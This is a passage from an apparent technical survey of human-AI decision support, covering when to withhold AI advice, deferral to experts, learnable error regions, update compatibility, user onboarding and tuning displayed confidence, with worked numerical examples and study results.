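The larger gain on the linear score is somewhat suspect. About 30% of the defendants in the data broke their terms, so the lower of two estimates is closer to the outcome roughly 70% of the time. A rule trained to predict which estimate is closer can therefore do well by showing the algorithm's estimate mainly when it is lower than the person's. The learned rule chose correctly 74.1% of the time, which is not much better than 70%. The linear score also favours low estimates, because the best-scoring estimate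 is zero whenever the true risk is under 50%. With a cut-off at 30% risk, people using the learned rule wrongly flagged 22.9% of the defendants who kept to their terms, against 38.0% for people who always saw advice, but they missed 51.4% of those who broke them, against 41.8%. A rule that favoured low estimates would produce this pattern, although the experiment can't confirm that this was the cause.

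Noti and Chen also found what they call a scarcity effect. Among people who got advice at random, those who happened to see less of it accepted it more often (a correlation of −0.23). The switching rates in $\Delta$ thus depend on the rule itself, and a developer who measures them on a system that always advises will probably underestimate them. Constant advice also changed how people judged cases before they saw the advice. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and people who saw its estimate every time almost stopped estimating zero too. Unaided people estimated zero 10.5% of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. Under the learned rule, people still estimated zero 11.0% of the time.

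### Advisers fitted to one person

Noti and Chen's rule is the same for everyone. TeamRules fits one person's habits. In the procedure that Wolczynski and colleagues propose, the person first makes decisions, says how confident they are and accepts or rejects advice that contradicts them. From these records, the developer fits a model of the chance $p_i$ that they will accept a contradiction on case $i$. The algorithm then searches for if-then rules that minimize

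$$\sum_i \Big[p_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \neq y_i] + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \neq h_i]\Big].$$

Here $h_i$ is the person's own answer, $y_i$ is the correct one, and $\hat y_i$ is the recommendation, or $h_i$ if no rule covers the case. The penalty $\alpha$ represents the effort of weighing advice that contradicts the person's own judgment.

When there are two possible answers, showing a contradicting recommendation reduces the expected error by $p(2q-1)$, where $p$ is the probability that the person accepts it and $q$ is the probability that it is right. The system should show it only if this reduction exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $p=0.6$, the system should show a recommendation that is 80% likely to be right, which reduces expected error by 0.36, and withhold one that is 60% likely to be right, which reduces it by only 0.12. TeamRules also shows nothing when the estimated chance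 of acceptance is below one half, so, like confidence weighting, it does little to correct a person's confident mistakes.

*Why We Need Personalized AI-Advisors for Biased Human Decision-Makers*, a poster by Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, applies TeamRules to a simulated expert who diagnoses heart disease well in men and poorly in women. TeamRules advised less often than a model trained only for accuracy and concentrated its advice on the female patients.

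Fitting an adviser to one person requires data on many of that person's decisions. Detecting a 10-point effect of advice on someone's accuracy, for a single kind of case, takes roughly 300 cases with advice and 300 without. Modiste, the tool introduced in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt and Chen, 2023), starts with no information about the person and learns during use. It tries different forms of support, such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of experts, and shifts towards whatever has worked for this person on similar inputs. The method is a contextual bandit, so it has to use some cases to test options that may turn out worse.

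A policy for assisting people can have goals other than accuracy on the current case. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment with three policies, which chose the type of assistance to improve immediate accuracy, how much people learned, or both. Offline reinforcement learning trains such a policy on logged interactions, without trying it on new people during training.

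### Handing over a case with guidance

The deferral systems of the previous section either keep a case or hand it to a person. Two papers from 2026 add the choice of what the person sees. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) lets the system answer alone, pass the case to a radiologist, or pass it on with the AI's reading. The researchers used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI help. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled the readings into one average expert.

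The AI alone was right on 92.0% of the findings, the pooled radiologist on 91.9%, and the radiologist with AI help on 92.3%. The three-way system reached 97.5% and sent 38.2% of cases to the radiologist. An ordinary two-way deferral system reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

Guidance alone probably doesn't explain that gap. The best three-way router did just as well when its only input was which of 14 findings was in question. The AI clearly beat the unaided radiologist on some findings, and their averages were almost equal, so the radiologist must have been better on others. A two-way router that chose between them by finding should therefore have beaten both. The trained one didn't, which suggests a training problem, and the researchers suspect overfitting. On two larger X-ray collections, where they had to simulate the AI-assisted radiologist, the two-way router did beat its baselines,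 and the three-way router led it by 3.8 and 1.6 points.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses among several experts and several sources of advice, each with its own fee. For a given expert, a source is worth using only if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. An expert who performs worse alone can be the best choice with advice from the right source.

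The obvious training loss multiplies one smooth loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of advice, but minimizing it can lead a system to choose the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert has an expected loss, including fees, of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. One version of the product loss scores each expert by $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the expert's expected losses without and with advice, and a lower score is better. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system would choose the second expert because the first does badly with advice it should not be given.

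Their own method estimates two error rates for each choice, one for cases that a reference expert gets right without advice and one for cases that expert gets wrong. Suppose the reference is the same expert working without advice, who errs on 20% of cases. In the paper's example, the expert's error rate with advice is 10% on the cases they would have got right and 60% on the others. The advice then spoils 8 cases in 100 and repairs 8, so it doesn't reduce total errors and isn't worth any fee. The spoiled and repaired cases correspond to the two terms of $\Delta$, which the method estimates separately. The method needs the reference expert's unaided answer on every training record, which is easy to get from a program but laborious to collect from a doctor.

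### Advice that repeats what the person knows

Accurate advice can also do harm. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds of a fracture. A shadow on the X-ray favours a fracture three to one, but the patient's easy movement favours no fracture five to one. The combined odds are 3 to 5, a 38% chance, so the radiologist judges a fracture unlikely. An AI that has only the image correctly reports 75%. If the radiologist treats this as new evidence, they count the shadow twice, which raises their odds to 9 to 5, or 64%, and changes their answer.

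*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the benefit of advice into the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for using the advice badly. Withholding advice is best when the penalty is larger than the value.

A later paper by the same group, which MIT announced in November 2026, turns this into a rule for when to withhold advice. Kong and colleagues measure how much evidence the person and the AI each have, and what share of the AI's evidence the person already holds. Suppose the person doesn't notice this overlap at all and otherwise gives the AI full weight. If the person already holds 50% of the AI's evidence, advice always beats the person working alone, though the AI alone does better still once it has 1.62 times the person's evidence. If the overlap is 90%, the system should withhold advice while the AI has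 less than 0.80 times the person's evidence, show it up to 1.07 times, and let the AI decide beyond that.

In this model, though, double counting does limited damage. For a person with full trust and complete neglect, the formula implies a loss of at most about 1.5 percentage points compared with working alone. Overtrust increases the loss, and some undertrust protects against it.

The ChatBench data, which cover 2,199 answers by 315 people, show little sign of the problem. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and reached about 20% in mathematics. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust, advice would hurt only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. Advice raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, and the larger loss came from people ignoring good answers.

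Overlapping information may matter more when the person and the AI look at the same image. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* summarizes a study of hundreds of radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, yet those who had it did no better on average than those who didn't. They gave its predictions too little weight and double counted the information they shared with it, which made them worse when the AI was uncertain. Moehring argues that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information independent of what the person sees, can sometimes help more.

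Kong and colleagues' formula shows how this could work for a person who is right 76% of the time. An AI that is equally accurate but shares 90% of its evidence with the person brings the team to 76.6%. An AI that is right only 71% of the time but shares none of its evidence with the person brings the team to 81.4%. Someone who accounted for the overlap perfectly would get the same two results, so in this example the whole gain comes from the new information and none from correcting a bias in how the person handles overlap.

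Making the model larger doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap between its evidence and the person's. If it grows by drawing more evidence at random from the same pool, the expected share that the person already has stays constant. To reduce the overlap, a developer has to change the data or the training objective. Kong and colleagues recommend this but didn't train such a model. The closest evidence from real people is the WoofNette experiment, in which the weaker model made the better teammate, but the training in that experiment targeted cases where people were unsure.

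The interface could also help without hiding anything. MIT's announcement of the work, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), gives the example of a radiologist who is likely to take the AI's agreement as proof that a wrong diagnosis is right. The system could show the model's uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to look for other evidence.

### What people read into silence

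The simplest way to evaluate a rule for withholding advice is to take people's unaided answers from old records and assume they would answer the same way when the system shows nothing. But people who know that an AI has looked at the case and shown nothing may draw conclusions from its silence and answer differently.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested four messages on 198 people who judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80 images. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that the notice made people expect a hard image and concentrate more.

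Showing the AI's prediction without the notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. Given these effects, showing the prediction helps only if the AI is right more than 63% of the time. The AI was right on half of the test images, by design, and on 57.7% of all the images it deferred on. Withholding the prediction was therefore correct in both cases.

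In a preregistered study of 259 clinicians, silence had a less welcome effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave each clinician nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three causes. The first three came without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every cause. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were probably wrong. These are the results for the causes on which the AI's score was probably wrong:

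| | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the scores were withheld, clinicians no longer gave the extra unneeded treatments, but they missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. They may have taken a missing score as a sign that the cause was absent, or the causes with visible scores may have come to mind more easily.

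Based on old records, withholding should have produced a 12-point gain, from 50% back to 62%, but the clinicians gained only 5 points, reaching 55%. Part of the shortfall could be chance, since the difference between 55% and 62% wasn't statistically significant, and part could be tiredness, since the clinicians always saw the cases without AI first. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and a deployed system wouldn't have those.

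Explaining the silence didn't solve the problem, even though clinicians in the withholding group had to confirm before continuing that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Experience with such tools may help more. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used them before and by 13 points among the rest. However, that comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people.

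Noti and Chen's design avoids the problem on the current case because the person answers before the system shows or withholds advice, and that first answer stands if no advice is shown. But the person must fully judge every case unaided, so the system saves them no work. Where people see the advice before they answer, a developer can train the rule on cases where the system was present but withheld its advice at random. The second term of $\Delta$ then measures how people decide when they know the AI has given no advice.

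## Making a model's errors predictable to its users

A rule can withhold harmful advice from people. People can also filter it out themselves by ignoring the model on the cases where it tends to be wrong, as long as they can tell which cases those are.

Suppose a clerk checks insurance claims with a model that gets 80 out of every 100 right, and the clerk alone would get 70% of any kind of claim right. If the model's 20 mistakes are exactly the handwritten claims, the clerk will eventually notice, decide those claims without the model and get 14 of them right, for a total of 94. With a model of the same accuracy whose mistakes could fall anywhere, the clerk can't do better than accept every answer, and the total stays at 80.

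More generally, let the error region, the set of cases on which a model tends to be wrong, make up a share $s$ of all cases. If the model errs at rate $e$ inside the region and the person errs there at rate $u$, a person who takes over those cases raises team accuracy, compared with accepting everything, by

$$s\,(e-u).$$

For the handwritten claims this is 0.2 × (1 − 0.3), or 14 points.

### Parsimony and stochasticity

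*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) names two properties that affect whether people can learn an error region. A region is parsimonious if it has a simple description. "Older patients with high blood pressure" is simpler than "older patients with high blood pressure, or younger patients with low blood pressure". Stochasticity is how loosely the description fits the errors. It is zero if the model is always wrong inside the region and always right outside it, and higher if the model is right about, say, one in ten of the older patients with high blood pressure.

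A model's errors can be stochastic for several reasons. A model that generalizes well misclassifies some cases near its decision boundary. It may also use details that the user can't see, so two patients who look identical to a doctor get different predictions. Some outcomes are partly random, and training can't remove that randomness.

These four models are all right on 80% of claims, and the clerk is right on 70%:

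| Share of cases in the region | Errors inside | Errors outside | Team accuracy if the clerk takes over the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| 25% | 80% | 0% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| No region | – | 20% everywhere | 80% |

Parsimony doesn't appear in the formula. It determines whether the clerk finds the region at all and remembers it on a busy afternoon.

The formula also shows that knowing where a model tends to err doesn't help if the person is even worse there. In the WoofNette experiment, the standard model was weakest on dogs, but people alone were even worse at them, so overruling the model there would have lowered accuracy. The weighted model was weakest on objects, which people recognize easily. If people had classified all the objects themselves, accuracy would have risen from the model's 67% to 78.5%. The real teams reached 75%.

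### Learning Marvin's mistakes

Bansal and colleagues tested these properties in a game on Mechanical Turk. Players inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI named Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict or press a "compute" button, which earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if he was wrong, so it paid off only when he was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random so that players could not learn to do the inspection themselves and could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

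Players did learn when to override Marvin, but one worker's record shows how uneven the learning could be. This worker's Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker lost money on a small red circle, began overriding Marvin on small red circles, and then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to override Marvin on the blue ones, the worker made another mistake on a red one before working out that colour didn't matter. Most of the wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

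The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game. Scores were lower when describing Marvin's failures took two clauses ("red squares or small circles") instead of one, and they generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. But with the number of features fixed, scores rose as a single clause gained more conditions, because the errors became more specific. For example, "small red circles" covers fewer objects than "circles".

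The researchers varied stochasticity by changing how often Marvin failed inside and outside the region. When it never failed outside, the share of players choosing the better action rose over time towards 100%, even if Marvin was sometimes right inside. Higher stochasticity made it harder for players to learn when to trust Marvin. When it failed on 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside, the share choosing the better action stayed close to 50%.

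The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the region, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there. A player who gave up and pressed "compute" therefore lost almost nothing. The clerk with a pile of claims would have more reason to persist. On the other hand, the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably also removed some honest players who never found the pattern.

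Players in the game also learned after every round how they had done. A doctor who uses a model to predict readmission within 30 days has to wait a month to find out whether the prediction was right, and may see similar patients months apart, so learning an error region from experience would be much slower. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) still noted that little research had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect teams.

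### Choosing and constraining the model

These findings are easiest to apply after training. Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings, and several are often about equally accurate. Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing the one whose errors are less stochastic, and sometimes accepting slightly lower accuracy to get such a model. In the clerk's case, a model that is right on 78% of claims and wrong only on a recognizable 22% would give a team accuracy of 93.4%, well above the 86% in the third row of the table.

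To compare candidate models, a developer can run each one on cases it hasn't trained on, mark the answers right or wrong, and fit a small decision tree that predicts the errors from the features the user sees. *Beyond Accuracy* cites earlier work that used such trees for debugging. Each branch of the tree is a possible region with its own $s$ and $e$. The developer then needs to check the regions on a second set of fresh cases, because a search over many models and branches will find some regions that separate errors from correct answers by chance.

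Another option is to constrain the model during training, for example to a short list of if-then rules, as in the personalized advisers that Wolczynski and colleagues built. Tree regularization does something similar for neural networks by adding a penalty that favours networks a small decision tree can imitate. Both make the model's answers easy to anticipate, but the user also needs to anticipate its mistakes. If a lending model approves everyone who earns over $40,000 and rejects everyone else, users can predict every decision, but they can't tell from the rule which people above that line will default or which people below it would have repaid.

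Readable rules do help a user who knows something the rules leave out. A doctor who can see that a model relies only on medical records knows that it can't account for a patient who doesn't take their medication. In that case, only the doctor can easily describe the error region.

Bansal and colleagues also propose building parsimony and low stochasticity into the training objective, but say the algorithms for this need more work. Their experiments are good evidence that people can use a simple error region. But the researchers programmed Marvin's mistakes by hand, so the experiments don't show whether training can produce such a region at an acceptable loss of accuracy.

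### Updates that break the user's rule

A user learns the error region of one version of a model, and an update can change that region. Suppose the update raises the clerk's model from 80 right answers to 85, but the new model gets all 20 handwritten claims right and 15 of the 80 typed ones wrong. The clerk, still following the old rule, decides the handwritten claims without the model and gets 14 right. The clerk accepts the model's answers on the typed claims, and 65 of those are right. The team's total falls from 94 to 79, which is worse than the new model alone.

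Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem. They measure compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right, here 65 out of 80, or 81%. To raise it, they add a penalty for new mistakes. With $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ for the two models' answers and $\ell$ for the ordinary loss, the objective is

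$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1+\gamma\,\mathbb{1}[m_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i]\Big)\,\ell(m_{\text{new}}(x_i),y_i).$$

This is ordinary training with unequal weights, as in the confidence-weighting method. Each case that the old model got right counts $1+\gamma$ times. With $\gamma=0$ this is normal retraining, and with $\gamma=4$ a new mistake on a case where the user has learned to trust the model counts five times as much as a mistake the old model also made. In experiments with people, an update to a more accurate but incompatible model could lower the team's performance.

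Compatibility usually lowers accuracy somewhat, because the penalty pulls a model of limited capacity towards its predecessor's strengths. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to each user to improve this trade-off. In one test, the version fitted to each user improved it by between 3.9% and 60.5%, though several other variants made it worse for some users. These "users" were six family-relationship categories in a dataset, such as wife and own child, so the result is weak evidence of how real people adapt.

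The penalty helps protect users from new mistakes where they trust the model, but it doesn't help them notice that an old weakness is gone. Suppose the clerk's model improves to 99 right answers and its one mistake is on a typed claim. It still gets 79 of the 80 claims that the old model got right, so its compatibility is almost perfect. But the clerk still overrules it on handwritten claims, and the team gets 79 + 14 = 93 right, one fewer than before the update and six fewer than the model alone. With models improving as quickly as they now do, unnoticed improvements may be the more common problem.

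### Teaching the person instead

Developers can also tell users directly where a model makes errors. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers describe to users how a model performs on subgroups of cases. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the writing of such descriptions. In an earlier study, Mozannar's group had asked participants to describe groups of cases themselves. Only half did so accurately, and those who did performed significantly better.

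The automated method, IntegrAI, starts with records of people's unaided answers, the model's answers, and whether people chose to use the model when they had it. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It converts each case into a list of numbers, placed so that similar cases lie close together.
2. It searches for neighbourhoods where people would gain most by changing what they already do. If people already ignore the model on blurry highway photos, and should, there is nothing to teach. Limits on each neighbourhood's size, and a requirement that one action (use the AI or ignore it) be right for most cases inside it, keep the regions coherent.
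3. A language model reads examples from inside and outside a neighbourhood and writes a description. The program then looks for cases that contradict the description and asks for a revision.

One neighbourhood of road photos was first described as a highway at night in various kinds of weather. After the program found similar photos of busy streets that didn't belong in the neighbourhood, the description became a "clear and uncongested highway during the night".

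A person then goes through one lesson per region. They try an example, learn whether they and the model were right, and read the description with the recommended action and both accuracy figures. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, about 50 people per condition looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos with help from an object detector. In the second, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, which also gave a one-sentence explanation.

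| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After simpler lessons without descriptions | 80.4% | – |
| On-screen recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Lessons and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, people who had the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than people who had the model but no lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). They were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photo instead of 7.8. Their accuracy of 82.6% was 3.6 points higher than the model's alone, or about 2.4 standard errors, which is decent evidence of complementarity.

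It is much less clear that the written rules were responsible. People in the simpler lessons also practised with feedback on examples selected from regions that another algorithm had found, but they saw no descriptions. They were 2.2 points behind, a gap little larger than its standard error. Feedback on a few well-chosen photos may explain most of the improvement.

Repeating the rules on screen during the task didn't help people who had already taken the lessons. They pressed the "use AI answer" button on two thirds of photos, up from a quarter with lessons alone, and their accuracy was close to the model's.

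On the multiple-choice questions, the lessons had no effect. The model was 20 points better than the people, so there can't have been many regions where it made more errors than they did, and by $s(e-u)$ there was little to gain. The researchers also point out that GPT-3.5 often said in its explanations when it couldn't answer, which already warned people about some of its mistakes. These admissions are a form of stated confidence, and a later section covers how to train it.

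Everyone in these studies, including people who received no lessons, saw a card with the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several subgroups. For the traffic lights, the card said that the model was right on 86% of photos with no lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 90% of those with more than five. Users can't tell which figure applies to a photo without already knowing whether it contains traffic lights. At most, a careful reader could infer that the model misses lights when there are only a few more often than it reports lights where there are none, so its "no" deserves more suspicion than its "yes". A description of a model's errors is useful only if it uses features that people can see before deciding.

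Unlike the compatibility penalty, teaching users doesn't lower the model's standalone accuracy, and developers can write new lessons whenever the model changes. But users have to spend time learning with every update, and teaching can't help with errors that have no describable pattern.

### What people expect of a language model

With a general-purpose language model, users choose what to ask, and they rely on what they have already seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function: how a person's belief that the model will get question $x$ right changes after they see its answer to another question $x'$. A model's performance in use is then

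$$\sum_x d_m(x)\;\mathbb{1}[m(x)\text{ is right}],$$

where $d_m(x)$ is the share of questions $x$ among those that people give to model $m$. An ordinary benchmark fixes these shares in advance. Here they depend on the model.

As a result, a model can be at least as good on every question and still give worse results in use. In one of their examples, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the weaker model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic questions, which it always gets right. A user who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem trusts it with all of mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the stronger model gets two thirds of them right.

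Whether that makes the weaker model the worse assistant depends on how harmful mistakes are. For every three questions, one of each kind, the weaker model gives one right answer and the stronger gives two right and one wrong. If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right one does good, the stronger model has a net value of $2-k$ and the weaker has a net value of 1, so the weaker model is the better assistant only if $k$ is above 1.

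To measure how people generalize, the researchers asked them how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so the researchers used a model to pick out pairs where they were likely to. A small language model, BERT, predicted these changes from the text of the questions better than larger and newer models. When mistakes mattered little, larger models matched people's expectations better, but when mistakes mattered a lot, the trend reversed because people became overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction.

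GPT-4 was one of the largest models then. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a *Nature* article from the same year, reaches a similar conclusion about models of that generation. In AlphaGalileo's press release on the article, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, co-author Wout Schellaert argues that user supervision isn't the solution, because people rely too much on models and fail to recognize wrong answers at different levels of difficulty.

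### Easy questions in 2026

Models are now far more accurate, but they still sometimes fail where people least expect it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that most people find simple and tested 18 models on them. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a photo have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants.

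The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of the questions on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants within a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of this drop is expected even if mistakes fall at random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then give four right answers in a row only 88.5% of the time. Across twelve of the models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the consistent scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

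The researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore leaves out questions that all five models got right every time, so these scores are not typical error rates.

By the definitions in *Beyond Accuracy*, the top five models' errors are almost entirely stochastic. Each of these models solved every family of questions at least once, so there is no family that a model always fails and that users could learn to avoid. The models sometimes fail on questions much like others they have just answered correctly. A user who sees a model answer one variant correctly has learned less about the next variant than they would assume.

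One region of errors is fairly simple to describe. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. Users could follow a short rule, "Check anything that depends on looking closely at a picture," and people are good at these questions. If the same share holds for a model that is right 97% of the time, a person who took over every such question and made no mistakes would raise the score to about 99%, but would also redo many answers that were already right.

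On harder tasks too, how difficult a case is for people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared people and language models as judges of summaries. After accounting for the quality of the summaries and the strictness of the judges, it found only a weak correlation between which cases remained hard for people and which remained hard for models. Models had particular trouble judging consistency, and people had particular trouble with coherence. Some of the mismatch was related to visible properties of the texts, so a developer could predict some of the cases that people find easy and models find hard, and send those to a person.

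On everyday reasoning, by contrast, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in simple problems about cause and effect and found that people and models had trouble with similar versions. Both could work out when soup would get warmer, but did worse on soup left on a table, which gets colder. The errors were also stable, in that people who got a question wrong once were 3.84 times as likely to get it wrong the second time. Different language models also made remarkably similar mistakes. Users could learn a stable error region, but learning this one would help them little, because $e-u$ is close to zero when the person makes the same mistakes as the model.

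Training a language model to fit people's expectations would mean penalizing errors more on questions where users expect a right answer. The predictor that Vafa and colleagues built could supply the weights, much as predicted confidence did for WoofNette. The weights would keep changing, though, because each hard problem the model learns to solve makes people expect more of it on easier ones. A model could also do well on this objective by failing the impressive calculus problem. Users would then stop trusting it with calculus, and its accuracy on the questions they still asked would go up. To avoid rewarding that, the objective has to count the right answers that users miss out on when they stop asking.

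## Training confidence signals for their effect on the person

If a model marked each doubtful answer with a low confidence score, users wouldn't have to learn where it makes errors. But a score helps only if people give it the right weight, and they often don't, even when the score is accurate.

Suppose a person has a 60% chance of being right on any case. A calibrated model is 90% confident on 50 cases and 70% confident on another 50. Accepting every answer from the model would give 45 + 35 = 80 correct decisions. But this person, like some participants in the review experiments described earlier, distrusts any score below 80%. They accept the 90% answers and solve the other cases alone, which gives 45 + 30 = 75. If the system displayed the same model's 70% scores as 80%, they would accept every answer and the team would get 80 right.

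More generally, let $c$ be the true confidence at which accepting becomes worthwhile, as in the accept-or-solve formula, and let $t$ be the displayed confidence at which this person starts to accept. Any display that rises with the true confidence and shows $c$ as $t$ leads them to the right choice in every case. Here $c$ is 0.6 and $t$ is 0.8, so the display has to overstate the confidence. For someone who accepts too readily, it would have to understate it.

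Professionals underweight confident advice too. In an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who could see an AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone.

### Fitting the display to the reader

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) trained the confidence number shown to people for its effect on them, and left the model and its recommendations unchanged.

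The researchers began by recording how people respond to advice. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were, saw the advice as a marker on the same slider, and could then adjust their response. Between 49 and 79 people did each task, for a total of 7,871 responses. Participants changed their answer or their confidence about half the time. The researchers fitted two small neural networks to these records, one to predict whether a person would adjust their response and the other to predict by how much.

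The display has just two adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $q$ is the model's confidence in its recommendation, people see

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha L+\beta)}},\qquad L=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the display shows the true confidence. Raising $\beta$ to 0.54 turns 70% into 80%, 90% into 94% and 50% into 63%. The recommended answer never changes. The researchers held the two networks fixed and adjusted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent to minimize the log-loss of the person's predicted final response. This is a team loss with a reliance model learned from data instead of assumed. The best display had a large $\beta$, so it showed even weak advice with substantial confidence.

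The researchers then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and showed each person either the original or the tuned confidence. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports accuracy gains of about 2 to 6 percentage points. The tuned confidence raised British participants' accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gain was statistically significant with both countries combined (p = 0.009).

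The first round of data helps to explain where such gains come from:

| Task | People before advice | People after untuned advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The advice was more accurate than the people on every task, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. The larger gains came on paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. Participants had also been told that the advice was about 80% accurate, which was too low for those two tasks, so part of the benefit may have come from offsetting that figure. Adding 8.5 points to the 75.5% on paintings would still leave people well short of the advice alone. The tuned display made people defer to more accurate advice, which is useful where a person must decide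 but isn't complementarity.

In these experiments, the average answer of an earlier group of people stood in for the AI. It was roughly calibrated across the four tasks, with an average gap of about 7 points between stated confidence and accuracy.

### Confidence that fits the person's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez offer a way to change the number without making it false. Their theorem, that calibrated confidence can keep a sensible person from the best decisions, is easier to see with figures. Suppose a doctor treats a patient if the disease is more likely than not. The model states either 40% or 60%, the doctor's own first impression is either "unlikely" or "likely", and the four combinations are equally common. The table gives how often the patient has the disease:

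| Model's confidence | Doctor thinks unlikely | Doctor thinks likely |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 25% |
| 60% | 35% | 85% |

The model is calibrated, since the top row averages 40% and the bottom row 60%. The doctor's impressions are also informative, since the columns average 45% and 55%. The best policy treats the patients in the 55% and 85% cells and is right 70% of the time. But under this policy, a doctor who thinks the disease is unlikely must treat when the model's confidence is 40% and not treat when it is 60%. A doctor who trusts higher confidence more would not do that. The best policy for such a doctor is to treat only when both the model's confidence and the doctor's own impression point to the disease, which is right 67.5% of the time.

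The condition that rules this out is human-alignment. If $a$ is the model's confidence and $h$ the person's, then

$$P(\text{disease}\mid a,h)\;\le\;P(\text{disease}\mid a',h')\quad\text{whenever } a\le a' \text{ and } h\le h'.$$

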